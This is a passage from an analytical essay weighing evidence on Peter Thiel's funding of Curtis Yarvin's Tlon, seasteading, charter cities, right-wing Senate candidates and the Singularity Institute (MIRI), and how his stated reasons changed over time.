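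The date of the seed round is less clear, though most accounts place it around the company's founding in 2013. That November, TechCrunch looked for links between Thiel and the neoreactionaries and found Burnham's fellowship. It also mentioned a Founders Fund investment in an unrelated company, Counsyl, but not one in Tlon. Either the Tlon investment had not happened yet or it was not public.

Founders Fund's partners almost certainly knew about the blog if they invested after the article came out, because investors look up founders before investing. They probably knew even if they invested earlier, since Yarvin's authorship was an open secret among the people most likely to introduce him. He became more widely notorious only after the investment. A programming conference withdrew his invitation in 2015, and another lost sponsors and speakers in 2016 because it kept him on the program.

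### The personal tie between Thiel and Yarvin

Wolfe-Pauly told The Verge in February 2017 that Founders Fund had invested but Thiel was not personally involved. As chief executive, he would have known whether Thiel came to meetings or advised the company, but not necessarily what the Founders Fund partners discussed before investing. He also had good reason to play down the connection that month, because Thiel was advising President Trump, and Politico had just reported that Trump's strategist Steve Bannon read Yarvin's blog.

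The best evidence of a personal tie came out eight months later, when BuzzFeed News' *Here's How Breitbart and Milo Smuggled White Nationalism* (2017) published leaked emails of Milo Yiannopoulos, the technology editor of the right-wing site Breitbart. Shortly after the 2016 election, Yarvin told Yiannopoulos he had been "coaching Thiel". Yiannopoulos replied that Thiel certainly needed guidance on politics, and Yarvin answered, "Less than you might think!" Yarvin's remarks about election night at Thiel's house and about Thiel being "fully enlightened" come from the same exchange. Thiel declined to comment.

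Yarvin was writing to an ally he may have wanted to impress, and he was partly joking. He said his hangover had "lasted into Tuesday", which would be almost a week after the election, also held on a Tuesday. His presence at the house is the most believable part, because it is specific and Yiannopoulos knew people who could contradict it. "Coaching" could mean anything from regular political advice to a few conversations over dinner. Yarvin's opinion of Thiel's views is very hard to test, because if Thiel "plays it very carefully", as Yarvin added, he would sound much the same in public whether he agreed with Yarvin or not.

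In *The Moldbug Variations*, Pein (2017) took the emails as confirmation that the two men were "ideological comrades" and not merely business associates. He noticed the boasting and doubted that Thiel relied on Yarvin for close tactical advice, but thought Thiel's friends valued Yarvin's views. Pein also described an email that Yarvin sent him after Thiel took part in a public debate in 2014. Yarvin congratulated him on a book deal that Pein had mentioned only to some people at The Baffler. One of them had told Thiel at the event, so Pein concluded that Thiel had told Yarvin. This is plausible, but people gossip about book deals, and someone else could have told him.

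Thiel has said little about the relationship. At the 2014 debate, a New York Times reporter asked him about Pein's first article, and he called it "the full-on conspiracy theory", adding that nobody was sitting around plotting the future. Pein observed that this did not deny any of the particular links. In 2023 Thiel told The Atlantic that he did not think Yarvin's ideas would "work", but that he found Yarvin an "interesting and powerful" historian. By then he had reasons to keep some distance from Yarvin, so the remark isn't conclusive. It is fairly plausible, though, since many people find a writer's criticism of the present order persuasive but his proposed replacement absurd.

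Yarvin and Thiel evidently knew each other by 2016, and Thiel thought Yarvin worth listening to. This is consistent with Wolfe-Pauly's account, because Thiel could have been friends with Yarvin and still left dealings with his company to Thiel's partners. The earliest sign of direct contact, Pein's story, dates from 2014, probably after the seed round, so it is unclear whether the friendship led to the investment or resulted from it.

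### Yarvin's departure, return and second departure

Yarvin left Tlon in January 2019. In *A Founder's Farewell*, Yarvin (2019) announced that he had resigned as chief technology officer, director and voting shareholder, and had given his galaxies to the future Urbit Foundation. His family kept a nonvoting minority stake in Tlon and a few thousand stars, whose release was delayed for a long time by contract. He described these holdings as "just compensation" and not authority.

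During the cryptocurrency boom, the price of a star reached about $27,000 in late 2021, so the compensation of 2,000 stars would have been worth $54 million on paper. Yarvin could not have sold that many at once without crashing such a small market, even if his contracts had allowed it. By August 2024 the price had fallen about 96%, to a little over $1,000. Tlon had cut its staff in early 2023, and startups and developers left the network in what one of the Foundation's directors called a "mass exodus". Lehman told CoinDesk that venture investors wanted growth, which depended on companies the Foundation did not control.

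In August 2024, with only months of money left, the Foundation's board fired Lehman and brought Yarvin back to lead its strategy without a title. Chief technology officer Ted Blackman and senior engineer Liam Fitzgerald resigned, though Blackman planned to keep working on Urbit unpaid. A director said the Foundation would keep half its staff. Mars Review of Books' *What Just Happened with Urbit?* (2024), by a writer who had once taken on a book about the project, compared the meeting that announced Yarvin's return to a Greek tragedy.

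Yarvin returned to the Foundation, though some accounts say he returned to his company, Tlon, which remained a separate business. Founders Fund's stake was in Tlon, so his new job is not evidence that the fund wanted him back.

He planned to raise money with a new digital token that buyers could exchange for planets, and to attract people to Urbit as a social network before the operating system was ready. The fighting continued. By July 2025 Yarvin was executive director, and Rettig counted at least two more coups since the first. Yarvin wanted to build an anonymous social network for elites, called Moses, while his opponents preferred a project closer to an operating system. Rettig agreed with Yarvin that Urbit was "default dead", meaning that it would run out of money unless something changed.

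On October 9, 2025, the Urbit Foundation announced in *A New Epoch for The Forever Computer* (2025) that the galaxy owners had voted to replace its board. The new three-member board appointed a different executive director. According to the announcement, Yarvin was leaving to found a company that would build applications on Urbit. Rettig had expected a vote to remove the leadership, so Yarvin may not have left entirely by choice.

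In June 2025 Glickstein wrote that Urbit's users were living "under the domination of a king". The vote four months later counts against that description. Urbit worked more like the neocameral state Yarvin described on his blog, whose board can replace the chief executive. Yarvin had given away his galaxies in 2019, so unless he had acquired others he had no vote. Urbit began 2026 under new management, with several small organizations sharing the work, and it still had no product that many outsiders wanted.

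### A bet on computing or support for a thinker

Investing in Tlon in 2013 was commercially risky but not absurd. Plenty of programmers disliked keeping their data with Facebook and Google, and people were already paying for scarce digital property in the form of Bitcoin. If Urbit had caught on, Tlon's addresses could have become very valuable. At the 2021 peak, all the stars together had a nominal value of nearly $1.8 billion, more than a thousand times the seed round. Venture firms expect most of their early investments to fail and hope that one or two will pay for the rest. Andreessen Horowitz also joined the round, which suggests that the idea could attract money without Thiel, unless the firm's partners were drawn to Yarvin's politics too.

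How Yarvin spent his time also favors the commercial reading. He largely stopped blogging in 2013, when he began working seriously on Tlon, and declared the blog finished in 2016. He started a new political newsletter in 2020, after leaving the company. An investor who wanted more neoreactionary writing would have done better to pay him to write. The people he hired were mostly interested in the code. The Mars Review writer, who sat in on Tlon's weekly meetings, said the staff reminded him of artists, and a former employee told The Verge that Yarvin alluded to his ideology only occasionally.

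The investment makes more sense in some ways as support for a thinker. Urbit was a very unpromising product by ordinary standards, since it had no customers and programmers had to learn new languages to use it. Its main asset was Yarvin, whom Thiel's circle knew best as a political writer. Thiel had written in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, so Yarvin's blog would not have put him off as it did many others. Pein also cites the fact that Thiel "stood fast" when conferences turned Yarvin away, but this is weak evidence, because shares in a small private company are hard to sell and keeping them costs nothing.

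Rettig suspects that Andreessen Horowitz invested $4 million in 2025 less for the technology than for Yarvin's "network and star power", which had grown with Trump's return to office and Vance's rise. That may be right, but it doesn't help much to explain 2013, when Yarvin had a small following and no friends in the White House, and his reputation was more likely to drive customers away from Tlon than to attract them.

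The two motives, profit and interest in Yarvin's ideas, are also hard to separate. Early investors often say they bet on founders more than products, and Yarvin's readiness to throw out everything and start again produced both the blog and the software. A partner at Founders Fund could have admired that readiness without sharing his support for monarchy. The most useful missing evidence is the name of the partner who proposed the investment and the reasons given at the time. Without it, the hope of profit is enough to explain the seed money, while Thiel's interest in Yarvin's ideas may explain why his firm considered such an odd company.

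## Thiel's money for seasteading, new cities and right-wing candidates

Tlon is the only company on Thiel's list of investments that was run by a leading neoreactionary, but critics often count his much larger payments elsewhere as support for neoreaction. The Nation's *The Reactionary Prophet of Silicon Valley* attributes his funding of the Seasteading Institute, Tlon and right-wing politicians to his rejection of democracy. By the test set out at the start, the other payments are weaker evidence of support for neoreaction than the Tlon investment, and the political donations are the weakest.

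| Recipient | Thiel's money | Link to neoreaction | Strength as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasteading Institute | $1.25 million by 2011 | Neoreactionaries admire it | Weaker than Tlon |
| Pronomos Capital | Unknown part of at least $13.3 million | Same founder and similar aims | Weaker than Tlon |
| Praxis | Unknown, through Pronomos | Similar aims | Very weak |
| Super PAC for JD Vance | $15 million | Candidate cites Yarvin | Weakest |
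| Super PAC for Blake Masters | At least $10 million | Candidate borrows from Yarvin | Weakest |

### The Seasteading Institute

Patri Friedman, a software engineer who had worked at Google, founded the Seasteading Institute with Wayne Gramlich in April 2008. Friedman is a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman. The institute wanted people to live on floating platforms in international waters and try out new kinds of government there. Beyond a country's exclusive economic zone, which ends 200 nautical miles from shore, a platform would be governed mainly by the country whose flag it flew, and its owners could choose a lenient country.

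In his April 2009 essay *Beyond Folk Activism*, Friedman described government as an industry with too little competition. States already own all the land, so anyone who wants to start a new government must first win a war, an election or a revolution. Citizens rarely move to a better government because emigrating is so hard. On the ocean, he argued, founding a state would take only enough money for a platform. People who disliked their state could detach their homes and float them to another, so governments would have to treat residents well to keep them.

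Thiel pledged $500,000 to the Seasteading Institute when it opened. The libertarian magazine Reason noted that he had invested the same sum in Facebook in 2004. It also called the new pledge an investment, though it was a gift. In February 2010 he gave another $250,000 and promised to match other donations up to $100,000 until July 24. Press reports in 2011 put his total at $1.25 million, which leaves at least $400,000 in gifts whose dates are unknown.

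In little more than three years, Thiel gave seasteading about three-quarters as much as the $1,627,000 that MIRI credits to his foundation. The Seasteading Institute also depended on him much more than the Singularity Institute did. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The Serious Intent Behind a Ridiculous Idea*, Thiel supplied three-quarters of the funding listed on the Seasteading Institute's website, whereas his $250,000 was about 27% of the Singularity Institute's revenue in 2010.

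Thiel also spoke at the project's 2009 conference, where he called seasteading "not just possible, or desirable, but necessary", in a speech that the Seasteading Institute quoted when it announced his 2010 grant. Thousand Nations' *Peter Thiel’s Seasteading Conference Keynote* (2009), a post on a blog Friedman helped run, adds that he talked about why the number of countries matters. In the 2010 announcement, Friedman said he expected to launch the first seastead in 2015, but the institute missed that date. In January 2017 French Polynesia signed a memorandum with the institute about a floating development in a lagoon, but a year later the government said the agreement had lapsed. A company that grew out of the institute then tried to raise $3 million in cryptocurrency and failed.

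Friedman had ties to both of the movements Thiel is supposed to have brought together. He wrote for LessWrong, and in his essay he explains political activism in a typically rationalist way, as a bias humans inherited from small tribes in which one person could change the group's mind. For part of this he relied on the economist Robin Hanson, who had shared a blog with Yudkowsky. In the essay's reading list, he also recommends Yarvin's Moldbug blog, including *Against political freedom*, but warns that Moldbug exaggerates constantly.

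A passage quoted in *The dream of libertarian technotopia floating startup nations*, a discussion on Boing Boing's forum, mentions a public falling-out between Friedman and Yarvin in 2009, the year Yarvin's talk at the seasteading conference fell through. Friedman had therefore already quarreled with Yarvin, the movement's founder, when he wished for a "more politically correct dark enlightenment" in 2014.

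Friedman rejected democracy as a route to a libertarian society for two practical reasons: at most 16% of people hold libertarian beliefs, and candidates who refuse to sell political favors raise less money than those who sell them. But he didn't propose a single form of government to replace it. He thought nobody could know in advance which system was best, and he saw it as an advantage of seasteading that people could live by their ideals without imposing them on others. A group that wanted an elected parliament could build a platform and elect one. Yarvin thought he already knew which system was best, and his design gives residents no vote anywhere.

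The people at the 2009 conference don't sound like neoreactionaries either. Smith and Burrows quote the geographer Philip Steinberg and his colleagues, who compared its mood to a science fiction convention, a seminar in libertarian economics, a meeting of ocean engineers and a "psychedelic conclave of free-thinking anarchists". The speakers and guests kept citing Milton Friedman, Friedrich Hayek, Mancur Olson and Ayn Rand. Thiel's funding of the institute is good evidence that he wanted new places outside existing states, but weak evidence that he wanted Yarvin's kind of state.

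### The Cato Unbound essay

Thiel explained this interest in his 2009 essay *The Education of a Libertarian*, a response to Friedman's essay. It appeared in Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. For years, critics have quoted one sentence from Thiel's essay: "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible."

Thiel used "freedom" mainly to mean low taxes, free markets and freedom from collective control. As a student at Stanford he had started a newspaper to argue for these things, but he later decided it had mostly preached to people who already agreed. He thought the 2008 financial crisis proved that persuasion had failed, because government guarantees had encouraged reckless lending and the government then responded with more debt and intervention. In his view, the 1920s were the last decade in which an American could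 be truly optimistic about politics. Since then the number of people on welfare had grown and women had gained the vote. He called these groups "notoriously tough for libertarians" and concluded that they had made capitalist democracy a contradiction in terms.

Thiel proposed escaping politics altogether, and he named three places where technology might make this possible. The first was the internet, where PayPal had begun as an attempt to create a currency outside government control, but he admitted that an escape into virtual worlds might be imaginary. An escape into outer space would be real, but he didn't expect people to settle there before the second half of the century. Seasteading lay between the two, and he considered it realistic enough to fund. He described a "deadly race between politics and technology" that one person's invention might decide.

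The historical part of this argument is weak. Germany introduced compulsory health, accident and old-age insurance in the 1880s, when women there could not vote, so large welfare programs evidently don't depend on women's votes. Thiel's idea of freedom is also very narrow for a libertarian. In the same issue as Friedman, the political scientist Jason Sorens, who founded a project to move libertarians to New Hampshire, agreed that government had grown too large in the twentieth century. But he counted the end of racial segregation and the emancipation of women among that century's great advances in freedom. Brian Doherty, an editor at Reason, thought persuasion had worked better than Thiel and Friedman allowed, citing lower taxes and the deregulation of trucking and airlines.

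Most of the angry replies concerned women's suffrage, so Thiel added a clarification. He wrote that it would be "absurd" to suggest that women would lose the vote or that this would solve anything, and that no class of people should be disenfranchised. He called his original remark a commonplace observation about voting patterns. But he kept his low opinion of democracy, writing that he had "little hope that voting will make things better".

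Some other libertarians were unimpressed. A post on the Cato Institute's blog suggested that Thiel merge the Seasteading Institute with the Methuselah Foundation, an anti-aging charity he also funded, and create "a make-believe island where girls aren't allowed to vote".

Neoreactionaries liked the essay much more. Smith and Burrows report that both Yarvin and Nick Land refer to it, but quote no passage in which Yarvin does so. Land, in *The Dark Enlightenment*, calls the Cato Unbound discussion a milestone because well-known libertarians had been unusually open about their disappointment with democratic politics. It helped neoreactionary writers, who had a small audience, that a famous investor had reached one of their conclusions under his own name.

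Yarvin had published *Against political freedom* two years before the essay, so he didn't get his ideas from it. It is harder to tell whether Yarvin influenced Thiel. The Nation calls the famous sentence a "burst of Yarvinite glee", but Thiel doesn't mention Yarvin and could have found the idea elsewhere. He has said that *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book by James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, influenced him more than any other. According to Smith and Burrows, the book predicted that encrypted commerce would move online, out of reach of tax collectors, and that nation-states would eventually collapse. Thiel's essay makes a similar point about the internet, and the book appeared ten years before Yarvin's first post.

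Both men thought people would be better off with less politics. But Yarvin wanted to get there by giving each state a ruler whom no resident could vote out, while Thiel wanted to leave the rulers behind. A reader who accepted Thiel's complaint might well go on to accept Yarvin's solution, as some libertarians did, but Thiel does not propose a king, chief executive or board of shareholders in his essay.

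### The eight nonprofits at Breakthrough Philanthropy

The most useful evidence of Thiel's taste in charities is the full list of the eight groups at Breakthrough Philanthropy, a fundraising event he held in San Francisco on December 7, 2010. BusinessWeek (2011) observed that the groups had little in common apart from large ambitions and Thiel's money. He chose all of them himself, and the Santa Fe Institute, which took part, named the speakers.

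| Organization | Speaker | Main interest |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute | Christine Peterson | Nanotechnology |
| Humanity+ | Ben Goertzel | Enhancing human beings with technology |
| Santa Fe Institute | Chris Wood | The science of complex systems |
| Seasteading Institute | Patri Friedman | New governments at sea |
| SENS Foundation | Mike Kope | Reversing aging |
| Singularity Institute | Michael Vassar | Safe superhuman AI |
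| Singularity University | Neil Jacobstein | Teaching about fast-moving technologies |
| X Prize Foundation | Peter Diamandis | Prizes for technical breakthroughs |

Seven of the eight groups worked on science or technology, and only the Seasteading Institute had a mainly political purpose. According to Xconomy, Thiel told the audience that "extensive" technology copies what already works, while "intensive" technology makes the best things much better. He admitted that all eight groups might seem "really weird" to ordinary people, and argued that anything truly new will. The description is unfair to the Santa Fe Institute, a respected research center whose founders included Nobel laureates, but it fits most of the others.

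The list and his spending make a purely political explanation of his giving unlikely. Somebody who only wanted to weaken democracy would have had little reason to promote genome sequencing and nanotechnology. In 2006 he pledged $3.5 million to anti-aging research, more than twice what either the Seasteading Institute or MIRI ever received from him, according to the published totals. His foundation also supported the Committee to Protect Journalists and the Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against dictatorships. These would be strange choices for a committed neoreactionary, although donors can support conflicting causes, and he later helped to bankrupt Gawker.

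We can infer much less from the absence of neoreactionaries on the stage. Thiel had invited nonprofits with technical projects, and in 2010 Yarvin had an unfinished program and a pseudonymous blog but no organization to present. Even an investor who fully agreed with his blog would probably have left him out.

### Pronomos, Próspera and Praxis

After a decade of seasteading produced no settlements at sea, Friedman turned to land. In 2019 he founded Pronomos Capital, a venture fund for charter cities, which are new cities that operate under their own rules with a host country's permission. The Daily Beast's *The New VC Idea That Surely Won’t Backfire* reported that the fund had raised at least $13.3 million from investors including Thiel and Marc Andreessen. On AngelList, a site for startup investors, Pronomos lists Thiel first among its backers, who also include Balaji Srinivasan, Naval Ravikant,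 Joe Lonsdale and Tim Ferriss. Neither source gives Thiel's share.

Thiel's money in Pronomos was an investment, unlike his gifts to the Seasteading Institute. It was also less direct, since he may have had no say in where Pronomos put it. Writers who call Thiel the backer of a particular city are usually describing his funding of Pronomos, which in turn funds the city.

The most developed of these cities is Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán. Pronomos Capital calls it the "first modern startup city in operation" and says it works under a Honduran program for special zones with their own laws. Honduras's congress repealed the law behind that program in 2022, and its supreme court ruled the zones unconstitutional in 2024. Próspera kept operating, arguing that an investment treaty protected it. This is a serious problem for the theory of exit, since a city on another country's territory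 can lose its legal basis when that country's voters elect a different government.

Praxis, a company that wants to found a city for people attracted by its ideals, considered Greenland as a site. InsideHook's *A Startup Linked to Peter Thiel* calls Thiel Praxis's most prominent investor, but the link it describes is through Pronomos. That indirect link is very weak evidence that Thiel supports whatever Praxis's founders believe.

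Thiel was still one of the best-known backers of private cities at the start of 2026. *Patri Friedman*, a profile by the Foresight Institute, which was one of the eight groups at Thiel's 2010 event, introduces Pronomos as a firm "backed by Peter Thiel". Like funding for the Seasteading Institute, investment in Pronomos is weak evidence of support for neoreaction, because Friedman runs it and its investors can want better-run cities without wanting to abolish elections elsewhere.

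### Whether exit is one politics

Smith and Burrows would reject this distinction. They name four people as central to neoreaction: Yarvin and Land, who built the theory, and Thiel and Friedman, who supported it with money and arguments. If they are right about Friedman, a neoreactionary ran both the Seasteading Institute and Pronomos, and Thiel's funding of both would be as strong evidence as the investment in Tlon.

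Smith and Burrows base their case on what they call "architectures of exit", technical systems built so that people can leave but not vote. Seasteaders could sail away from a government they disliked, much as Urbit users can change stars. Both designs replace argument among citizens with competition among owners, and both leave most of the power with the people who write the initial rules. Smith and Burrows conclude that Urbit and the seasteading platforms express the same idea of freedom, in which leaving is the only right that counts.

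Neither project has attracted many people, but Smith and Burrows think this matters less than it seems. They borrow Land's term "hyperstition", a fiction that helps to make itself true because people act on it. Cyberspace, for example, began as an idea in novels and then attracted investors who built something like it. On this account, even a seastead that nobody builds can have a political effect, because it can lead wealthy people to think of countries as products and to stop caring about the one they live in. Smith and Burrows call the result fascism "on any definition".

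Some of the evidence since then supports them. Pronomos tells investors on AngelList that its cities will imitate Dubai, Hong Kong, Shenzhen and Singapore, three of which Yarvin had also praised. The Daily Beast quotes Pronomos's slogan, "the city is the product". A privately owned platform or city could also become very like Yarvin's sovereign corporation, whatever its founders intended. Residents can't easily outvote the landlord, and the right to leave is little use to people who can't afford to move or whom no other place will admit.

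The main objection is that libertarians had worked out the idea of exit long before Yarvin wrote about it. Albert Hirschman published the theory in 1970. David Friedman, Patri's father, described competing private legal systems in *The Machinery of Freedom* in 1973, and Timothy May predicted in 1988 that anonymous digital cash would limit what governments could tax. Gramlich and Patri Friedman were writing about seasteads from 2002, five years before the first Moldbug post. When Cavanaugh (2011) interviewed Thiel for *Reason* about "exit rights" and other subjects, he introduced seasteading as one of the libertarian causes Thiel supported. Free-market economists had also been praising Hong Kong for decades, so the overlap between Pronomos's model cities and Yarvin's doesn't show that Pronomos got the list from him.

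Exit also appeals to people with very different politics. *Cyber-Libertarian Exit* (2025), a paper by two American law professors, groups seasteads with cryptography, data havens, cryptocurrency and free culture, a movement for sharing creative work that has many supporters on the left. A writer for C4SS, a left-wing anarchist think tank, argues that left-wing causes have the most to gain from exit because oppressed people need somewhere to go. Finley (2013) made a similar point in *Geeks for Monarchy*, the TechCrunch article on neoreaction, and doubted that Thiel was a neoreactionary.

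Hyperstition also makes the argument too hard to refute. If a successful seastead would prove that neoreaction is spreading, and a failed one would still spread it by exciting people's imaginations, no result could count against the claim. Smith and Burrows make a stronger case when they describe how Urbit distributes power, because anyone can check who owns the addresses.

Their argument works better as a warning about consequences than as an account of motives. Libertarians and neoreactionaries want many of the same structures, so money for those structures helps both, but they want them for different reasons. Friedman values exit because it lets people try many kinds of society, including democratic ones, while Yarvin sees it as one of the few restraints on a ruler who otherwise has complete power. A donor who agreed with either of them could give to the Seasteading Institute, so we can't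 infer a donor's motives from the donation alone.

### The campaigns of JD Vance and Blake Masters

The largest sums went to support Vance and Masters, who had both worked for Thiel. Vance had worked at one of Thiel's venture capital firms before he ran for the Senate in Ohio in 2022. Masters, who ran in Arizona the same year, had been president of the Thiel Foundation and had co-written a book on startups with Thiel. *Peter Thiel's Secret Political Network Is Already Planning Life After Trump* (Dissent in Bloom, 2026) puts Thiel's money for Vance's campaign at $15 million and links to the federal filing of the super PAC that received it. Thiel gave at least $10 million to a super PAC supporting Masters. Masters lost, but Vance won and became vice president in January 2025.

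Both candidates had read Yarvin. On a podcast in 2021, Vance said that a future Trump administration should fire every mid-level bureaucrat, replace them with "our people" and defy the courts if they tried to stop it. He mentioned that Yarvin had written about such things. Nueva Sociedad, a Latin American journal that translated a New Yorker profile of Yarvin, treats the remark as a sign of how openly the American right had come to accept Yarvin's ideas. Masters repeated Yarvin's acronym RAGE, for "retire all government employees", and credited it to a friend.

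According to Jacobin's *Right-Wing Blogger Curtis Yarvin Is Wrong. Democracy Is Good* (2022), the two candidacies made it more plausible to call Yarvin the "house political philosopher" of the movement forming around Thiel, as Thiel's biographer Max Chafkin had. Vox went further and called Yarvin arguably the leading thinker of the New Right, a wider group that wants drastic action against what it sees as a left-wing ruling class. By then a conservative politician could have picked up Yarvin's ideas from Tucker Carlson's program, without Thiel's help.

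Vance's proposal partly resembles Yarvin's. Yarvin wanted to dismiss the civil service as a step toward ending elections, while Vance wanted an elected president to control it. American presidents routinely gave government jobs to their supporters until Congress began to restrict the practice in 1883, so Vance could also have taken the idea from American history. Vance's suggestion that a president might ignore the courts is much closer to Yarvin's views and much harder to reconcile with constitutional government.

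Thiel's donations have simpler explanations than Yarvin's influence. He had known both candidates for years, had employed them and could expect them to take his calls. Both also shared his wish for less immigration and a harder line on China. The first $10 million for Vance arrived in March 2021, about six months before the podcast, so Thiel can't have been rewarding what Vance said on it, though he may have heard Vance discuss Yarvin in private.

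The money also did less for Yarvin than an investment in his company. Super PACs spend most of their money on advertisements, and none of those millions is known to have reached Yarvin. Vance's voters chose him for many reasons, including Donald Trump's endorsement shortly before the primary, and few of them could have named Yarvin. Some of Vance's other donors may only have wanted a Republican Senate.

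The $15 million for Vance alone is about nine times what MIRI credits to the Thiel Foundation and more than thirteen times Tlon's whole seed round. Counting it as neoreactionary funding would suggest that Thiel cared far more about neoreaction than about AI, whereas the sums are fairly close without it. The money is weak evidence of his motives, but he helped start Vance's career, which has probably done more to bring Yarvin's ideas near power than Urbit did.

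### Thiel's political giving up to 2026

Thiel remained interested in politics after the 2022 campaigns, but less consistently. Dissent in Bloom describes a 2019 meeting in Rockbridge, Ohio, where Thiel, Vance, the donor Rebekah Mercer and the political organizer Chris Buskirk began planning for the longer term. But in 2023 Thiel told The Atlantic that he would not give to any candidate in the 2024 election, and he stayed out of the presidential race in which Vance became Trump's running mate.

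Thiel was not among the biggest spenders on the 2026 midterms either. RecentlyHeard's *Meet The Megadonors Who Have Poured $1.2 Billion Into The Midterms* (2026), a copy of a New York Times analysis from late August, does not include him among the seven largest donors, who had each given at least $67.6 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ranked first, at $115.3 million together with their firm. The Times explained their spending as an attempt to shape the rules on cryptocurrency and AI. That commercial motive could account for the spending without any influence from Yarvin, even though their firm had also invested in Tlon.

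In an October 2026 interview quoted in Political Wire's *Peter Thiel Breaks with Trump Over Iran War* (2026), Politico still called Thiel a major Republican donor. Thiel said the United States should not have gone to war with Iran, which put him at odds with the administration in which Vance was serving.

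## Why Thiel gave and why he stopped

Thiel began giving to the Singularity Institute before neoreaction existed, and he was probably still giving when Founders Fund invested in Tlon. His account of the gifts changed considerably between 2007 and 2023, so the dates are a useful check on it.

| Date | Singularity Institute (MIRI from 2013) | Yarvin, exit and politics |
|---|---|---|
| By February 2006 | Thiel's first dated gift | |
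| April 2007 | | Yarvin starts his blog |
| 2007 | Second dated gift | |
| 2008 | | First pledge to the Seasteading Institute |
| 2009 | | Cato Unbound essay |
| 2010 | Gifts reported by the staff | Second dated gift to the Seasteading Institute |
| 2012 | | Super PAC for Ron Paul |
| Probably 2013 | | Founders Fund invests in Tlon |
| Winter 2013–14 | Match for other donors | |
| Winter 2014–15 | Last dated gift | |
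| 2016 | | Supports Donald Trump for president |
| 2021–22 | | Super PACs for JD Vance and Blake Masters |

### What the order rules out

Thiel's first dated gift to the institute came more than a year before Yarvin's first post, so he can't have picked it for its agreement with neoreaction. His older right-wing views could still have drawn him to it. In the mid-1990s he co-wrote *The Diversity Myth*, a book attacking multiculturalism at Stanford. But the institute's work had nothing to do with campus politics, and a donor who cared mainly about that had many better places to send money.

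Thiel also did not abandon AI safety for Yarvin. Tlon most likely got its seed money about a year before Thiel's last pledge to MIRI, which was as large as any of his known gifts to the organization.

Thiel's political money in those years went to support Ron Paul, a libertarian congressman who was running for president. In 2012 he gave $1.7 million to a super PAC for Paul, according to press reports copied into *Thiel Interview In New York Times*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board. That is slightly more than the total MIRI credits to his foundation. Paul wanted the federal government to do much less, while Yarvin wanted to give a chief executive control of all of it.

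### His reasons in 2007

The best evidence of why Thiel gave is Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*, an interview by the magazine's science correspondent, Ronald Bailey, at the second Singularity Summit in September 2007. Thiel called the institute's staff "really smart people working on an important problem". In his philanthropy, he looked for work that would benefit all of humanity but that no market would pay for, with results 20 to 40 years away. He said companies wouldn't wait that long, and governments and universities avoided anything too unconventional. He considered the institute "a great example" of such work, along with research on extending life.

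By this rule, Thiel didn't need to think a superhuman machine was likely. He declined to give the Singularity a probability because nobody can run an experiment on a one-time event. But he said that nobody could have estimated the probability of a communist revolution in the early twentieth century either, and that people would have been wise to worry about one. He also thought people could easily imagine a changed climate but found it almost impossible to imagine computers running the world.

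Thiel's answer to another of Bailey's questions included most of the arguments he later made against Yudkowsky. Bill Joy, a former chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had argued that humanity should give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology because they were too dangerous. Thiel agreed that they were dangerous but thought Joy's plan would bring about the future Joy feared. If responsible people stopped, the Chinese military or terrorists might carry on, and stopping everyone would take "a totalitarian world-state". He wanted people in free countries to "hit the accelerator really hard".

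This was compatible at the time with the conference organizers' fear of a badly made AI, though it was an odd thing to say at their event. The institute meant to help build a safe AI, preferably before someone careless built an unsafe one. A donor who thought AI development could not be stopped had a good reason to fund the institute.

### Stagnation and unpopular ideas

The belief that technology has stagnated, for which Thiel later became known, can't have been his main reason for the first gifts. In 2007 he told Bailey that computing and biotechnology were "accelerating very quickly", though he complained that government was holding back research on aging. *Peter Thiel disagrees with you* (Parloff 2014), a Fortune profile, dates the stagnation thesis to about 2008. Thiel argued that computers had improved enormously over 40 years while energy, transportation, medicine and space travel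 had disappointed, and that this explained why wages had hardly risen since 1973.

Thiel feared that a lack of growth could lead to global conflict as well as low wages. He told Parloff that it would make politics less stable. In a 2007 essay he had written of a "secular apocalypse", in which nuclear war, disease or climate change kills everyone. So he shared the institute's belief that humanity could die out, though he increasingly saw too little technology as a danger, as well as too much.

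Thiel may have hoped that AI would end the stagnation, but there is little evidence of this from the years when he gave. In a 2015 Conversations with Tyler interview, *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him which breakthrough would end it and suggested AI or biotechnology. Thiel said AI felt "slightly overhyped" and went on to talk about self-driving cars. By 2025 he saw AI as almost the only field in which anything was happening, but that was ten years after his last dated gift to MIRI.

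His preference for ideas that others dismissed is much better documented. He told Cowen that eccentric scientists were dying out because universities had less room for them, and that society talks people out of original ideas before those ideas are fully formed. His book *Zero to One* opens by asking readers what truth very few people agree with them on.

He also disliked Kurzweil's version of the Singularity, in which "all you have to do is sit back, eat popcorn" and watch the future arrive. Yudkowsky's group probably appealed to him more because it believed the outcome depended on what a few people did beforehand.

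Thiel also wanted his gifts to attract attention. He told Parloff that a good cause should do some good by itself and also "draw awareness to a broader set of issues". His foundation gave $350,000 to Modern Meadow, a company that grew leather from animal cells, under a program meant to show how little money went into physical technology. He could likewise use a gift to the institute to make a point about the future, even if its staff never built anything.

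By the time of the profile, in September 2014, his interest in at least one of these causes was fading. He spoke of seasteading almost in the past tense and called it "quite hard to do, both technologically and culturally". He made his last dated pledge to MIRI a few months later. He may have stopped partly because he was tiring of the charities he had taken up in the 2000s.

### His account at the Oxford Union

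Thiel explained this in a January 2023 speech to the Oxford Union, a student debating society. *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), a blog post, transcribes the passage. Thiel recalled that around 2003 people expected AI to be good on the whole if someone worked hard to make it friendly. The Singularity Institute had "pushed a sort of accelerationist utopian technology". By 2015, he said, it no longer seemed to be pushing AI as fast and had become an "escapist Burning Man camp", a reference to the Nevada desert festival popular with technology workers. He thought it had gone from transhumanism, the wish to improve human beings with technology, to the Luddite wish to hold technology back.

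Thiel said that an April 2022 post by Yudkowsky had finally confirmed his suspicion. In it, Yudkowsky announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy, arguing that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem (getting AI to pursue what people want) and could at least fail with slightly more dignity. He published it on April Fools' Day, but he has been pessimistic enough elsewhere that Thiel was right to take it seriously.

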